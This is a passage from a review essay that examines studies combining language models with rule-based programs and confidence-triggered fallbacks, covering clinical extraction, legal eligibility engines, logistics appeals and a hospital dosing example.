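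A trigger of the same kind worked in *Codifying the Judge* (2026), where small programs judge which of two answers is better and pass low-confidence pairs to a language model. For most combinations with smaller models, accuracy was highest when the programs passed on between 32% and 42% of the pairs, and it exceeded the model's accuracy when judging every pair. A confidence trigger can evidently help if the score is informative and the second method is good at the cases it receives.

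*Who labels best?* reports an even larger gain on CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A rule-based program extracted the findings, and language models then corrected roughly nine in ten of its 647 failures, which raised the median F1 from 0.81 to 0.99. But the study seems to have identified the failures by comparing the program's output with the reference labels. A hospital has no such labels for new reports. It would miss some failures and send the model some labels that were already right, so its median F1 would probably not exceed 0.99.

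The trigger can be something other than a confidence score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, Wang (2026) used simulated jet-engine data, with a small neural network that follows the sensors and calls a language model when a trigger fires. A trigger based on how far the readings departed from normal missed fewer than 5% of critical events while calling the language model at only 6.2% of time steps. A trigger based on the small network's uncertainty did far worse, with an area under the curve of misses against calls of 0.290, compared with 0.014 for the first trigger (lower is better). The equivalent for a hospital might be to check every dose that is unusual for the drug, whatever its confidence score.

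### Rules that check or decide

The strongest results for rules come from systems with no confidence trigger. *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes a system from Bern in which GPT-4 extracts facts from scan reports and a program checks them against medical rules before it assigns the final labels. On 206 reports on patients with prostate cancer, the F1 for deciding which patients qualified for a study was 0.63 for GPT-4 alone and 1.00 for the combined system. The F1 for finding recurrent cancer rose from 0.95 to 1.00, and the share of correct values for a blood marker, PSA, rose from 96.6% to 100%. Physicians scored 1.00, 0.99 and 98.1% on the same three tasks, respectively.

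The largest gain was on study inclusion, which suits a program because it mostly involves applying written criteria. A perfect score on 206 reports is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. The rules also cover only one disease and one type of scan.

Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, use rules for the date arithmetic. A small language model trained on biomedical text marks the planned tests and the time phrases in a doctor's note and links each test to its time. A program converts each phrase into a number of days, so "in 2 weeks" becomes 14. On 259 notes, this pipeline had an F1 of 0.997 for complete pairs of test and date, compared with 0.510 for a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B and 0.528 for GPT-4o-mini. It still reached 0.986 on tests that did not appear in the training notes. The two larger models found nearly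 all the tests but got many dates wrong. For example, GPT-4o-mini turned "in approximately two months" into a date 304 days in the past.

The way the answers were marked also favoured the rules. The program counts every month as 30 days, and so do the reference answers. If a patient seen on 1 July should return in two months, the program gives 30 August, and a model that answered 1 September would be marked wrong. This can explain only some of the errors, because GPT-4o-mini's dates were off by 24 days on average. Laufer and colleagues point out that a language model with access to a calculator would recover most of the difference. The experiment is better evidence for giving date arithmetic to a program than for replacing the model.

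The eligibility engine in *Confidently Wrong* gave the expected answer in all 225 of its main test scenarios, but the expected answers came from the same formal rules that the engine runs, so the perfect score shows only that it applies its rules consistently. The language models' results are more informative. One set of scenarios uses an invented law under which spacecraft crew need 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected 7 of 68 applicants, including a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence.

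A month later, the model made one error on the same scenarios, although its name had not changed. GPT-5.4 also improved, from two errors on 58 insurance scenarios to none. The paper argues that such unannounced changes are a reason to prefer fixed rules, because a company cannot rely on an accuracy it measured last month. This is a fair argument for regulated work, although both changes were improvements and have largely closed the original gap in accuracy.

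Better evidence for the engine comes from 949 cases in nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions whose labels the authors did not write. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points over Anthropic's models. Its largest leads over GPT-5.4 came mostly from the format of the prompt. The authors have a commercial interest in the result, since their company, Aethis, is deploying the engine.

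Wang proposes a simpler check for the jet engines but did not test it. In 20 of 1,600 diagnoses, the language model rated the severity low or medium although the sensor readings were far from normal, and Wang suggests escalating such cases automatically. (The paper describes 99 diagnoses in almost the same words, so the true number is unclear.) The check needs no confidence score and takes one line of code. It can flag only a disagreement between the readings and the diagnosis, so an engineer would still have to find out which was right.

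*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* reviews 21 studies that combined language models with rules or structured medical knowledge. The median improvement was 9% where the symbolic part only structured the output, 16% where rules guided the text, 26% where the system retrieved knowledge, and 40% where a program could veto an answer or make the model try again. This trend fits the results from Bern but is weak evidence. Only 14 studies reported comparisons, an average of three or four per group, and the groups differ in much more than how much authority the rules had. The review rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias, and only nine had tested their system on outside data. Systems with a veto took 2 to 88 seconds per answer and cost up to 100 times as much.

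### Failing to reach the fallback

A model that has to choose the fallback itself may fail to do so. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four open decision models to choose among 15 categories and a fallback called "Other". Each question came in two versions, one with the right category among the 15 and one with a wrong category in its place, which made "Other" the correct answer.

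One set, TREC50, sorts questions by the type of answer they require. In a separate test, the model Intern-Decision correctly classified 329 of the 500 TREC50 questions. On those 329, it was right 97.9% of the time when the correct category was listed, but only 23.1% when that category was missing and it should have chosen "Other". For example, when "distance" was missing from the list for a question about how far Denver is from Aspen, the model chose "mountain".

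The result depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. The 23.1% comes from a prompt that defined "Other" as any category the other options did not cover. Over all 500 questions, Intern-Decision correctly chose "Other" 22.6% of the time with this definition and 59.4% of the time when the prompt named the categories that belonged to it. Another model, Kev, correctly chose it 74.0% and 88.0% of the time, so not every model has this weakness.

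The study also compared three ways of making the choice. The table gives Intern-Decision's results with the harder definition.

| Method | Right on both versions of a question |
|---|---|
| The model chooses directly | 21.0% |
| A program applies a threshold to the model's scores | 53.4% |
| The model names the category and a program looks it up in the list | 65.8% |

The researchers fitted the threshold on separate labelled questions, and its results are some of the most direct evidence that scores can improve the decision to hand over a case. The threshold raised correct use of "Other" from 22.6% to 75.6%, but it also raised unnecessary use from 1.4% to 20.6%. Having a program do the lookup worked even better, which is another reason for a hospital to apply its threshold in a program. No rules took over after the model chose "Other", so the study did not test whether handing over cases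 would have led to better outcomes.

### Missing rules and misread inputs

On the separate set of 139 appeals, the logistics company's rules were right 74.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 without any rules was right 82.7% of the time, and approving every appeal would have been right 77.0% of the time. Zha and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to one missing rule, which rejects an appeal that disputes an earlier audit finding without new evidence. The rule was in the written guidelines but not in the program, because it made little difference on the appeals used for development. They estimate that including it would have raised accuracy on the 139 appeals by about 6 percentage points.

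Rules can also fail because a field doesn't mean what the programmer thinks it means. An earlier version of the guidelines rejected appeals that showed a certain liability code. But the company's system displays the current code, which the reviewer may have changed minutes earlier while granting the appeal. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in that round of testing, though each round had at most 20 cases. A hospital program could make the same mistake if it read a "current dose" field that a nurse had already updated.

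Rules go out of date as well. Within one week, the logistics team added five rules to cover new patterns in the appeals. Until someone adds such a rule, the program keeps applying the old ones, and nothing in its output shows that practice has changed. Simplifying the rules can also lower accuracy. When an expert replaced 62 written rules with a four-rule decision tree, the accuracy of models following the rules fell to about 67%, lower than that of models with no rules.

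These failures are easy to miss if the test set suits the rules. Claude Opus without rules scored 43.8% on the 993 development appeals and 82.7% on the set of 139, so the rule program beats it by 36 percentage points on the first set and trails it by 9 on the second. The prompts may explain some of this difference. In another test, on 64 questions about hearsay evidence, revising written rules raised average accuracy from 83.9% to 92.2%, but the researchers based the first revision partly on errors in the same questions.

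### Are rules too brittle?

The studies suggest that whether rules break when the wording or the circumstances change, as critics say they do, depends mostly on how much of the task the rules cover. The follow-up notes contained 549 different ways of stating a time, and the date rules handled nearly all of them. But a language model had written those notes to a fixed scheme with 28 kinds of test. When Laufer and colleagues looked at 20 real notes, only 19 of the 48 follow-up instructions fitted the scheme. Many of the others changed a medication, asked for a general specialist visit or gave no time. A perfect version of the pipeline would therefore have captured at most 40% of the instructions. Low coverage does much less harm if the rules can return no answer, as when the hospital's rules supplied only the doses that matched a single pattern and left the rest to the pharmacist.

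The program in *Who labels best?* shows how an average can hide the same problem. It was right on 98.5% of items, but its F1 was only 0.81, compared with 0.92 for radiologists. Most items were presumably absent findings, which are easy to get right, so the errors would be concentrated among the findings that matter.

Language models can be brittle too. In *Confidently Wrong*, prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately cut its wrongful rejections from 7 to 4 but created 20 wrongful approvals. A developer who changes a rule can at least see which conditions the change affects.

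### Evidence from live use

The logistics company ran its rules for 22 days with the model fallback switched off, so the deployment provides no evidence on how well handing cases over works. The paper says the deployment covered 3,349 appeals, but that is the total of its three test sets, and the researchers assembled the held-out set just before the 22 days began. The company's auditors also saw the program's recommendation before they decided, which may have made the program look more accurate than it was. Aethis is trying its engine in UK immigration cases, where solicitors still make every decision.

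It can be hard to predict how often a fallback will trigger. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, a safety filter passed some requests to another model. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* reports that this happened to 243 of 500 health questions, and that another 21 answers stopped partway through. The share passed on ranged from 26% to 89% across medical topics. Anthropic had reported a rate below 5%, but that figure covered whole sessions across all uses, so the two are not directly comparable. This fallback was triggered by a safety filter rather than a confidence score, and it led to another model rather than to rules. Still, a hospital could badly misjudge its pharmacist's workload if it relied on an average from general use.

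The hospital could measure the benefit of a confidence-triggered fallback fairly easily. It could run both the model and the rules on every low-scoring letter and have a pharmacist establish the right dose without seeing either answer. If the model is right on 70% of these letters and the rules on 85%, about 120 letters per method would usually be enough to detect the difference, and fewer might be enough if both methods process the same letters. Since 200 in every 1,000 letters score low, the hospital would need about 600 letters to get 120 low-scoring ones. To find out whether the fallback also saves time or changes how carefully staff check, the hospital would have to assign low-scoring letters at random to the rules or the pharmacist and follow the patients' records.
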